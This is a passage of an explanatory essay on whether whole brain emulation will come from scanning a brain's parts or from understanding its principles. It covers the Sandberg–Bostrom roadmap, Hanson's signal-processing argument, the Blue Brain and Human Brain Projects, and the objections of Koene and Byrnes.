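# Copying a brain or understanding it: which will come first, and whether a minimal copy needs the principles

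## The two routes and the questions that divide them

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a brain in software. In the usual proposal, researchers scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for the idea, written after a workshop in Oxford, and later surveys of the field still use its definitions.

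One route is to copy the brain by measuring its parts, their connections and their responses, then running the resulting model whether or not anyone can explain why it works. The other is to understand the brain by working out what its circuits compute and on what principles, then writing software that does the same. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, make a similar distinction between bottom-up and top-down research. They compare the bottom-up approach to simulating a microprocessor from its transistors, but note that it is harder for brains because transistors come in a few types, while neurons have many parameters that all have to be measured. They also hope that people would learn how brains work from such a model, so progress on each route can help the other.

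### The parts of a nervous system

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branching projections called dendrites and sends signals along another projection, the axon. The outgoing signal is usually a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the cell fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000 and a human about 86 billion, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

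Neurons signal to one another at synapses, mostly by releasing a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of that effect is the synapse's strength. Strengths change with use, and long-term memory depends on those changes.

A neuromodulator is a chemical signal that changes how neurons respond, often slowly and beyond the synapse that released it. It can switch a network from one firing pattern to another without changing the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected the list to grow.

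A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. The full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete connectomes at single-synapse resolution only for small animals such as the worm and the fly. Nearly all come from electron microscopy, which shows cells' shapes well but reveals little about their chemistry, so a connectome records which cells connect but much less about what each connection does. Silent synapses, for example, lack the receptors they need to pass a signal on, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that they look like any other synapse in micrographs.

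### Simulation and emulation

In everyday speech the two words are near synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them with a little notation. A system has a state x(t), which is everything about it at time t that matters for what happens next. A rule f, the dynamics, takes the current state and the inputs I and gives the next state. A second rule, g, turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

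A model has its own state X, dynamics F and output rule G. It is a simulation if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F also equals f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This rules out a model whose outputs match only because someone designed G to produce them.

One calculator might multiply 7 by 8 by adding up eight 7s, while another looks up the product in a stored table. The two simulate each other without emulating each other. A machine that does the repeated addition in binary instead of decimal does emulate the adding calculator, because its states correspond one to one with the original's and follow in the same order.

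Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match, and a network of as few as three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to stay below the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and tie it to a chosen level of biophysical detail. This is necessary because F = f has no meaning until we specify what x includes. The same program may be an emulation if x includes only spikes and synaptic strengths, but is at best a simulation if x also includes protein concentrations.

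Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn to reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, so it is a good simulation on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would find the stored trace of the memory or report that there was none. A diary captures very little of a brain, and even a far richer record would capture too little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a recording of a whole lifetime's experience would take under 2×10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. That is at most two bits per synapse, and those bits would also have to specify which two neurons each synapse joins.

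A model's name does not show which kind of model it is. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. However well the "twin" predicted the data, it would count as a simulation in this vocabulary until someone showed that its internal dynamics also matched the brain's.

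### Knowing the parts and knowing what they are for

The two routes rest on different kinds of knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of cortex is organised and how that structure responds to signals, from functional understanding, which covers why it is organised that way and what it computes. "Principles" here means functional understanding. They hold that the two are logically separate, so someone could know every component and interaction in a brain without knowing how these produce intelligence.

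Suppose, to use their example, that the brain binds separate features into a single percept when neurons fire rhythmically in sync. Knowing this is part of functional understanding. A modeller who doesn't know it will still see the rhythm appear if they model the neurons and synapses correctly.

Detail knowledge is still hard to get. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that every neuron is in principle unique, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels, the pores that let charge through its membrane. If the differences had no pattern, researchers could learn nothing about one cell by measuring another. The hope is that neurons fall into a limited number of types. Another way to learn the responses is system identification, in which researchers perturb a component and infer what it does from how it responds. Boyden and Körding propose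 to do this across the whole worm by activating neuron A and recording what happens to neuron B. Each measured input-output function would become a piece of the model, without anyone having to explain it first.

Chris Eliasmith's models, by contrast, use fairly simple neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), he reports that they have reproduced several kinds of high-level behaviour, along with physiological data. He takes this as evidence that brains perform those tasks without relying on the biophysical mechanisms his models leave out. He acknowledges that other tasks may need more complex neurons, and that a test on the scale of the human brain is a long way off.

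### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a model could represent a brain, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. Higher numbers mean finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, and the links between them |
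| 3 | Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single spikes and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
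| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most of the argument concerns levels 4 to 6. At level 4 a neuron is typically a point neuron, with no spatial shape. It sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Its synapses can strengthen or weaken with recent use.

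Level 5 includes the shape of each neuron. The modeller divides the cell into compartments small enough to have a single voltage, and treats the membrane as an electrical circuit in which each type of ion channel is a variable resistor. A neuron's shape matters if its dendrites do some of the computing. There is evidence that branches combine their inputs nonlinearly, so that one neuron can act like a small network, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that perhaps no point neuron can reproduce this.

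Level 6 adds the chemistry in each compartment. Chemical processes inside neurons take from under a millisecond to weeks, and some of them affect how the cell responds to its next input.

For a human brain, the roadmap's order-of-magnitude estimates of computing power are 10¹⁸ operations per second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6. Its memory estimates rise only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes between levels 4 and 5, but reach a million terabytes at level 6.

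The need for understanding falls as the level of detail rises. A model at level 1 or 2 needs a small amount of very complex information, such as what a region of cortex computes, while a model at level 10 needs a huge amount of simple information about where molecules are. Someone who relies on principles therefore starts at the top of the table, and someone who relies on scanning starts further down. A coarse level is enough only if there is scale separation, meaning that one can predict events at the larger scale without tracking those at the smaller.

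The consensus in an informal poll at the 2007 workshop was that emulation would probably require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, but that mature ones could run mostly on levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. The poll covered only a few invited experts and is nearly twenty years old.

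### What would count as success

The roadmap also ranks the possible achievements. The lowest are a parts list (every object at a given size, with its properties and interactions) and a complete three-dimensional scan. Combining them yields a brain database, which is still not an emulation.

A functional brain emulation runs the database accurately enough to show a substantial range of a brain's basic activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An individual emulation is more like one particular brain than like any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom name three further criteria, concerning social roles, consciousness and personal identity, and mostly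 leave them aside.

The comparison between the routes depends a good deal on whether the goal is a species-generic emulation or an emulation of a particular individual. General principles might conceivably be enough for a species-generic emulation, but an individual emulation needs measurements of that person's brain, because general principles cannot supply details such as the name of the person's first teacher.

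### Three questions

Arguments about the two routes tend to treat three questions as one. Which route will produce a working emulation first? Does making a working copy require understanding the brain's principles, even if the copy can include unnecessary detail? And does making a minimal copy require understanding them? A minimal copy is the smallest set of measured structure and modelled processes that still produces the desired behaviour.

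The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, for instance, assumes that researchers have to gain partial understandings of the brain on the way to emulating it. This could be a forecast about the order of discoveries or a claim that a working copy requires understanding the brain, and evidence for one would do little to support the other.

Making a working copy of a machine does not require understanding the principles it works by. Suppose the manual for an old games computer is missing. A team could photograph the chips, trace every transistor and simulate the electronics. If the measurements are good enough, the games will run without anyone on the team having to know what an instruction is.

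The transistor model, however, is enormous and slow. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that ordinary emulators reproduce what the processor and memory do to stored information and leave out the electronics. To write one, an engineer has to know that the machine works on bits and what each instruction does to them. If trial-and-error pruning of the transistor model could never produce that description, then the minimal copy needs the principles even though the larger one did not. Which route succeeds first is a separate question. If someone found the machine's manual before the microscopes were ready, understanding would come first, even though copying would have worked without it.

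The level of detail a copy needs may also vary across the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that reproducing an analogue video effect could require a detailed simulation of the electronics, so the smallest adequate copy might simulate the transistors in one part of the machine and omit them everywhere else. They expect early brain emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because nobody will yet have the experience to tell which elements are strictly necessary. On that view, the minimal copy would come after the first one, perhaps decades later.

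### Minimal copies and the 2025 checklist

Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar phrase, "minimal brain emulation", for something else. Theirs is a checklist for whether a model counts as an emulation at all. It requires a model to

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, and
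- run at the timescale of spikes.

Even the first item is open to some argument, because the full report requires 90 percent of the neurons for a "whole brain", while the accompanying website requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

A model could meet every item on the checklist and still behave nothing like the animal, because the report treats accuracy as a separate, quantitative matter. A minimal copy must behave correctly by definition, but it might fail the checklist. For example, it would replace a thousand neurons with a compact module if that preserved the desired behaviour. It might also need things the checklist does not require, such as neuromodulators or lasting changes in synapses.

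Other lists are longer. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models that also have multi-compartment neurons, non-neural cells, growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* acknowledges that no official list exists and offers its own, which includes hormones and plasticity. These lists are judgements, because nobody has yet found out which features can be left out. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) includes which structures are essential, rather than nice to have, among the unknowns that researchers must resolve before they scale up to mammals, and suggests doing this work in brains of under a million neurons.

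## The case that detailed copying will come first

People who expect copying to come first think it will take longer to find out how a brain produces intelligence than to find out how its parts behave, and that an emulation needs only the second kind of knowledge. They can think this without thinking that brains are simple. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the argument under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding".

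### Parts and local rules

Recall that a brain has a state x and a rule f that turns the current state into the next one. Nobody could write down f for a whole brain directly. But each part of a brain responds mainly to the few other parts that act on it, so f breaks up into many small rules. If xᵢ is the state of part i, N(i) is the set of parts that act on it, and Iᵢ is any input from outside the brain, then

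xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(t), x_N(i)(t), Iᵢ(t))

Parts of the same type can share a local update rule and differ only in their measured parameters. An emulation therefore needs these rules and a database of all the necessary low-level information about the brain. Scanning supplies most of the database, and experiments on samples of each type of part supply the rules. A computer uses the rules to update every part once, moves time forward by a small step, and repeats.

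A detailed copy of a brain's parts and their interactions should behave like the original without anyone programming that behaviour, because the real brain's behaviour also comes from its parts acting on one another. A team that copied every synaptic strength would also copy the memories those strengths store, even without knowing which synapses held which memory.

So far this shows only that copying could work, and concluding that it will work first also requires a claim about pace. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that if scanning or computing power is the bottleneck, extra money can expand the facilities fairly easily, but it does less to close gaps in neuroscientific understanding. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, says emulation is attractive because it seems to need no conceptual breakthrough, while even the most optimistic person would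 give almost no chance of anything near a full understanding of the brain by the 2060s. That comparison is a little unfair to building from principles, which might not need a full understanding either.

### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their proposal to be what the computer scientist Nick Szabo calls a falsifiable design, in which the designers of an untested technology list their assumptions and the experiments that could expose the false ones. The table gives the five assumptions that matter most here. Sandberg and Bostrom state outright what would refute scale separation. The other entries in the last column follow from what each assumption claims. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.)

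| Assumption | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A Turing machine could compute the brain's activity, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour | A process in the brain that affects behaviour and that no program can reproduce |
| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore everything finer and still get the behaviour right | A demonstration that no such level exists |
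| Component tractability | People can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | Parts whose responses stay unpredictable however thoroughly researchers measure them |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could actually build can run the model | Proof that even the coarsest adequate model needs more computing than any practical machine could supply |
| Non-organicism | The parts and their interactions are enough, without total understanding of the brain | A model with every part and interaction right that still does not behave like the brain |

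Computability would be hard to refute in practice. If an emulation failed, its builders would suspect a missing ion channel long before uncomputable physics. Non-organicism would also be hard to refute, because a team could always blame a failure on an interaction it had overlooked.

Scale separation is easier to test, and tests could show either that brains have it or that they lack it. Physicists can accurately simulate the growth and decay of a laser beam's modes without following the huge number of atoms that interact with its oscillating field. They can't ignore the small scales in a turbulent fluid this way, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Brains are at least somewhat sensitive to small events, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision. That result is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons, but less of a problem for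 models detailed enough to include each neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that one cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple model of how signals and connection strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. Another might lie between single molecules and their concentrations. Researchers could test this by emulating a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and checking whether each version reproduces the original's functionally relevant behaviour. If one does, scale separation exists at that resolution or a coarser one, at least for that piece. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because it might come from a bad measurement.

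The assumptions also have to hold at the same level of detail. Because the finest levels require too much computing and the coarsest require too much understanding, the case depends on there being an intermediate level that is self-contained, has parts people can characterise, and can be run on a computer.

Mandelbaum doubts that a connectome is detailed enough to copy a brain. If neurochemistry or other details beneath the wiring matter, he argues, it is much less clear how to achieve emulation, and a molecule-for-molecule copy would require far too much information to be feasible soon. This is a good objection to anyone who expects a wiring diagram to be enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't expect that. Their working range of detail already extends down to ion channels and chemical concentrations. For their position, the objection suggests that copying would be harder, but it does not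 show that a copier needs to understand the brain's principles.

### How much understanding copying still takes

Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the argument: "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Before the scan, researchers need theories to determine which data are relevant. Afterwards, they need some understanding of higher-level phenomena to judge whether the model works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a successful team to understand a wide range of low-level phenomena but still be far from understanding how the brain's highest-level abilities arise.

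Sandberg and Bostrom favor the retina as an early target for emulation because it is accessible, not too complex and already somewhat well understood. Neuroscientists have also studied columns of cortex heavily, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that poor knowledge of the columns' inputs, outputs and function could make it very hard to develop emulation methods on them. Researchers can't judge whether a copy of a column is good enough without knowing which of its signals matter to the rest of the brain.

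So copying needs some functional understanding, but how much is disputed. Knowing what a circuit outputs requires much less understanding than knowing how it produces those outputs, and if knowing the outputs is enough, copying keeps most of its advantage. Sandberg and Bostrom call the amount needed small, but they had no way to measure it in 2008. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes gives reasons to think it is large.

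### Hanson's argument from signal processing

The economist Robin Hanson argues that scale separation should hold in brains in particular. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". He expects people to make ems while complex brains are still poorly understood, so they will be able to copy ems and run them at different speeds but make only a limited set of tweaks to their design. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it is enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels of organisation.

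*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* quotes and disputes the book's central passage, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Turning input signals into changes of state and output signals is the brain's primary function. It is what evolution designed brains to do.
2. Evolution made this processing robust and efficient. The physical variables that carry signals should therefore be fairly isolated from the far more numerous other variables in the brain, so that changes in those rarely disturb them.
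3. Ears and eyes show this isolation, which is why engineers have been able to make useful artificial ones. Most brain signals also take the form of spikes, which are especially easy to tell apart from everything else.
4. Brain cells are small, made of ordinary atoms and limited in complexity, so people should eventually understand how they encode, transform and transmit signals, and be able to read the relevant states from a scan.
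5. People can emulate any signal-processing system that they understand that well. A brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, so whoever can emulate the cells can emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost.

If this is right, most of a cell's chemistry is housekeeping that a copy can ignore. The argument depends most on its second step. Evolution favours signals that irrelevant events don't corrupt, but it also reuses whatever mechanisms are at hand, and a cell could use the same chemistry to maintain itself and to carry information. For instance, Byrnes points out that neurons can store information through changes in gene expression. Hanson's reasoning makes isolation likely in general, but it doesn't establish how many exceptions there are or whether a working copy could do without them.

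Artificial ears and eyes support part of the argument by showing that a device can stand in for a biological signal processor without reproducing its cells. But the engineers who built them knew what an ear or an eye is for and what sort of signal it should deliver, so these devices are at least as much a success for understanding as for copying. In the argument's last step, "sum" must also include chemicals that drift between cells and any contribution from cells that aren't neurons.

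Hanson expects step four "within a millennium at the most". Because that bound is so loose, he is arguing that emulation will happen, without addressing whether people will work out the brain's principles in the meantime.

### Cells against whole brains

*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares emulation with ordinary AI, meaning every other approach to writing smart software. It argues that both require people to understand something well enough to build a functional replacement for it. Ordinary AI has to replace nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation only has to replace what cells do for brains, which is to take in signals, change state and send signals out. A model cell doesn't need to reproduce or fight off predators, so it can omit most of a real cell's complexity.

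Emulation also needs good scans and cheap, fast computers, but Hanson argues that both requirements depend on how simple a model of a cell can be. With a simpler model, the scan has to capture less detail and a smaller computer can run the emulation. Which route is harder therefore depends mainly on whether cells or whole brains are harder to model.

Hanson agrees that a brain can't be simpler than one of its own cells, but points out that the best *model* of a brain's abilities could still be simpler than the best model of a cell. For that to happen, intelligence would have to be achievable in a much simpler way than the one evolution found, while evolution's way depended on intricate cells that no model could simplify. Evolution would also have to have not produced the simpler design, despite strong selection for designs that use fewer resources.

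Hanson bets against that because people do a very wide range of tasks, and it may take a complex system to do them all even if a simple system can do each one. By contrast, the cells that handle the first stages of sight and hearing seem to do something fairly simple for the brain, and most cells in most other organs do something simple for the body. A commenter who had worked in a neural simulation lab replied that networks had been easier to model there than detailed single neurons. But those networks used a basic learning rule in place of real neurons' chemistry, and nobody would have accepted one as a replacement for a brain.

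Part of the argument is out of date. Hanson wrote that artificial systems had managed only a small range of human tasks, and in *The Age of Em* he expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. Schons notes that large language models have now surpassed people at many cognitive tasks, and nobody has yet emulated even a mouse brain. Replacing much of what brains usefully do has turned out to be easier than copying one. But nobody built those models by working out the brain's principles, and they don't reproduce any brain's internal dynamics. A team that wants an emulation still has to choose between modelling the cells and understanding the circuits, and the success of language models doesn't affect Hanson's argument about that choice, which rests on cells being simple.

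### Why the first copy might be wasteful

Builders who don't know which details of the brain matter can include more than they need. An unnecessary process makes the copy slower and more expensive, but leaving out a necessary one makes it fail, perhaps without any clue why. Builders can therefore reasonably err on the side of detail until they know better, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect. Their roadmap is mainly about when and how the first copy will work, and they leave its "best" form for later.

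*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that a model that includes metabolites needs ten million times as much computing power as a model of spiking neurons. Whether this delays the first copy depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, every unnecessary process in the model adds to the delay. If it is scanning or neural modelling, there may be plenty of spare computing power by the time the data are ready, and the extra detail would add little delay.

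Each additional process also brings parameters that someone must measure or guess, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention that biologically realistic models often have too many free parameters. If the parameters are badly wrong, adding the process can spoil a model that would have worked without it. Including everything is therefore safest for structure that a scan can read directly, and riskier for chemistry that researchers have to estimate.

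Once a copy works, its builders can trim it by removing one process, running the copy again from the same starting state with the same inputs, and putting the process back if the behaviour suffers. Researchers can't make such a clean comparison in a living brain. How far trimming could go without a theory to guide it is a separate question, which doesn't have to be answered before the first copy is built.

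### Markram's proposal

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made the related claim, in Scientific American, that scientists could simulate a brain without first unraveling all its mysteries (Markram, 2012). He wrote that a simulation would help solve those mysteries by giving scientists a framework for what they already knew and letting them predict what they didn't. Markram won a great deal of funding to act on this idea. He directed the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and proposed and at first led the much larger European Human Brain Project.

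In each cycle of his procedure, the team gathers all the data it can find, programs the model to obey the biological rules those data suggest, runs it, and compares the behaviour of the simulated proteins, cells and circuits with experiments. If the results disagree, the team rechecks the data and refines the rules. If they agree, it adds more data and extends the model to more of the brain.

Markram departed from the scanning approach. He agreed with critics that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and planned instead to find the rules of brain growth that determine what types of cell a brain has, where they sit and how they connect. A computer would then generate the wiring from those rules. This still relies on detail knowledge, because someone could know the rules for which cells connect without knowing what the circuit computes. But it could only produce a typical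 brain, since the rules don't contain a person's memories.

His early evidence was a model of a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. When the team gave it a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, spikes spread between the layers and oscillated as they do in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed the oscillation. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument predicts this kind of emergence. But it was a modest test, because many networks of neurons oscillate, including ones with the wrong details.

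### What the two projects built

Markram's article included a timetable that put a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023. Three years earlier, he had told a TED audience in Oxford that a human brain was possible within ten years. Genetic Literacy Project's *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human* (2019) recounts that this deadline passed without success. Neither project met the dates in the timetable either.

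The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. The rat microcircuit it published in 2015 grew into one of the most detailed models of brain tissue ever made. The version used in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* had 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. An algorithm predicted its wiring from anatomical data. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It covers eight subregions of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. That is about 2 percent of the neurons in a rat's brain, based on Markram's figure of 200 million.

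The model is a fair test of working from the bottom up because once the team had fitted a parameter at one level, they did not change it at a higher one. For example, they fitted the strength of a synapse to recordings from pairs of cells and never adjusted it to improve the network's activity. That left ten free parameters for the whole network, all describing input from the parts of the brain that the model leaves out. With these set, the model reproduced the millisecond timing of cortical responses to simple stimuli, and the team used it to recreate five published laboratory experiments, two of which they had used for calibration.

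A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* praised the model's scope and realism but objected that most of the simulations covered only one or a few columns, and that none corresponded to an animal performing a task or feeling a relevant touch. The reviewer also asked what anyone learned from the model conceptually. The team answered that their main goal was a well-characterised model that others could use for such questions. Other researchers have started to use it that way. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used a part of the model with about 210,000 neurons to investigate the electrical signal that a whisker flick produces at the scalp, which is the sort of help with understanding that Markram had promised.

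The model also provides a test of generating wiring from rules. Electron microscopy of mouse cortex had shown that different types of inhibitory neuron prefer particular targets. When Isbister and colleagues rewired the model to follow those preferences, they had to recalibrate its outside input to restore the target firing rates. Responses to stimuli also became much stronger in the upper layers and arrived later in every layer. The original rules had left out preferences that affected the model's behaviour, and the team knew to add them because other people had mapped real tissue.

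By the end, Blue Brain had modelled, by its own count, 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse brain has, and 88 billion synapses. In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the team defined success as having the algorithms for semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brain tissue. They added that the results capture average information and do not exactly reproduce any specific brain, and that lesser-known areas have only simplified models.

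The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023, involved around 500 scientists, and received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. Scientific American's history of the project, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, credits it with detailed maps of some 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. The project also built EBRAINS, an online platform of brain data and simulation tools.

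The project nearly collapsed early on. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues cut much of its cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. An independent committee recommended returning cognitive and systems neuroscience to the core programme, and in 2015 the board replaced the three-person leadership. Markram attributes the conflict to funding and to colleagues who were not ready to unite under a single vision.

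Critics think the Human Brain Project lacked the ideas to make sense of its data. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. Defenders reply that simulating a whole brain was never the official objective. According to the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the consortium's stated goal in 2012 was to lay "the technical foundations" for a new kind of computer-based brain research. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an expert review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) judged the project by the infrastructure it delivered and were strongly positive. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, took EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* as confirmation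 that the project had changed how neuroscientists work.

Both readings are accurate, but they concern different promises. The project delivered a platform that thousands of researchers use, but not the brain that Markram advertised while competing for the grant. Several of the review's measures of success are counts of the institutions that use or contribute to EBRAINS, which are weak evidence of how closely any model resembles a brain.

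The missed goals don't refute Sandberg and Bostrom's argument, which is about what happens when the low-level data are right and complete. Neither project had such data for any whole brain. The missed goals do count against Markram's belief that rules could fill the gaps on his timetable. He had tied that timetable to the growth of computing power, which has largely grown as he expected. Schons reports that researchers have run a basic model on the scale of the human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 120 times slower than real time. But the largest piece of rodent brain imaged for its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, so anyone who models the rest still has to assume how its neurons connect.

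## The case that the principles will come first

The argument for copying depends on a team being able to work out what each part of a brain does to its signals without knowing what the whole is for. Randal Koene and Steven Byrnes both doubt this. Koene thinks nobody can check a copy without a good understanding of the original, and Byrnes thinks the parts are too strange and varied for anyone to get them right from the bottom up. Both still want a scan, but they claim that nobody will turn it into a working emulation until people understand how brains work. This is a more modest claim than saying that someone will build a brain from principles alone.

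### Koene's argument from testing

Koene is a computational neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and took part in the Oxford workshop of 2007. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he accepted non-organicism, the assumption that a brain's parts and their interactions are enough. He complained that the 2008 roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and neglected system identification. He said the important thing in system identification is to know which signals matter. For example, someone examining an unknown chip would record voltages as 1s and 0s and ignore the heat.

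His example was Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, a replacement for part of a brain region that helps to form memories. Berger used Volterra expansions, which write a system's output y as a sum of terms in its past inputs u:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) u(t−a) + Σ k₂(a,b) u(t−a) u(t−b) + …

The first sum weights each past input separately, the second weights pairs of past inputs, and so on. Researchers can fit the weights k to recordings without knowing what a hippocampus is for.

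Koene gave understanding a fairly small role at that time. He suggested that understanding something in biology may amount to making a good model of it. He wanted a complete study of the brain's receptors and proteins, but thought some of it might be unnecessary if maps of wiring and activity worked well enough. He added that more understanding "certainly helps with validation", and warned that validation would be tough if researchers picked small pieces of tissue arbitrarily.

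By 2021 that warning had become Koene's main point. In the podcast episode *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (Brain Inspired, 2021), he said his views had shifted as he learned more about the practical problem. He now called the case for copying without understanding "a bit naïve", because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data correctly, converted it into the right parameters and put those into the right kind of model. Researchers have to test each of these assumptions, he argued, and to test whether a model works like a human hippocampus, they need a fairly good understanding of how a human hippocampus works. Only then can they ask whether the model reproduces a particular person's hippocampus.

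He still holds that nobody needs to understand everything about Steve. People have to understand a great deal about human brains in general to build a testable model of one, and data from Steve's brain will then tune the model to be him. Nobody has to interpret the details that make Steve different from other people.

Testing a model of the brain may not require understanding the brain. A team could record from a living hippocampus, set some of the recordings aside, and check whether the model predicts them, all without a theory of memory. But this would test the model only in the situations the team recorded. The model will also never match the recordings exactly, so someone has to decide which mismatches matter. If its spikes arrive a few milliseconds late, for example, that might be harmless, or it might ruin learning, since the relative timing of spikes helps determine which synapses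 strengthen.

A team copying a brain could put off these judgements by testing only the finished brain, whose behaviour anyone can recognise. But if the brain fails, the team won't know which of thousands of pieces is wrong. Koene's argument therefore seems right for any real team, which would have to build and debug a brain piece by piece. The argument shows that the team must know what each piece should do and how precisely the piece must do it. It is less clear whether the team must also know why the piece works that way.

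### Two kinds of source code

Byrnes comes to the subject from AI safety and spends much of his time on questions such as why certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* contrasts the program that copying a brain would produce with the one that understanding it would produce.

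The copier's program is an enormous list. An entry might record that neuron 782384364 has certain intrinsic properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. The other program looks like unusually complicated machine-learning software. It contains readable learning algorithms, with variables named "value function" or "prediction error vector", along with giant databases of numbers that nobody can interpret. These databases come from a scan of one person's brain and hold that person's beliefs, desires and experience.

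The second program would still be an emulation of an individual, and most of it would come from scanning. Byrnes wants people to understand the machinery that does the learning, but he is content to copy what it has learned. Koene draws a similar distinction between brains in general and Steve. Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because he thinks an emulation that nobody knew how to modify would be safer.

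### Neurons that fire together without synapses

His first example concerns breastfeeding. Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, normally fire one to three spikes a second, independently of one another. About every five minutes while young are suckling, all the cells fire a burst of 50 to 150 spikes within a few seconds. The burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the mammary glands release milk. In a book that Byrnes quotes, Gareth Leng, a physiologist who studied this reflex for decades, asks what synchronises the cells, given that neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them.

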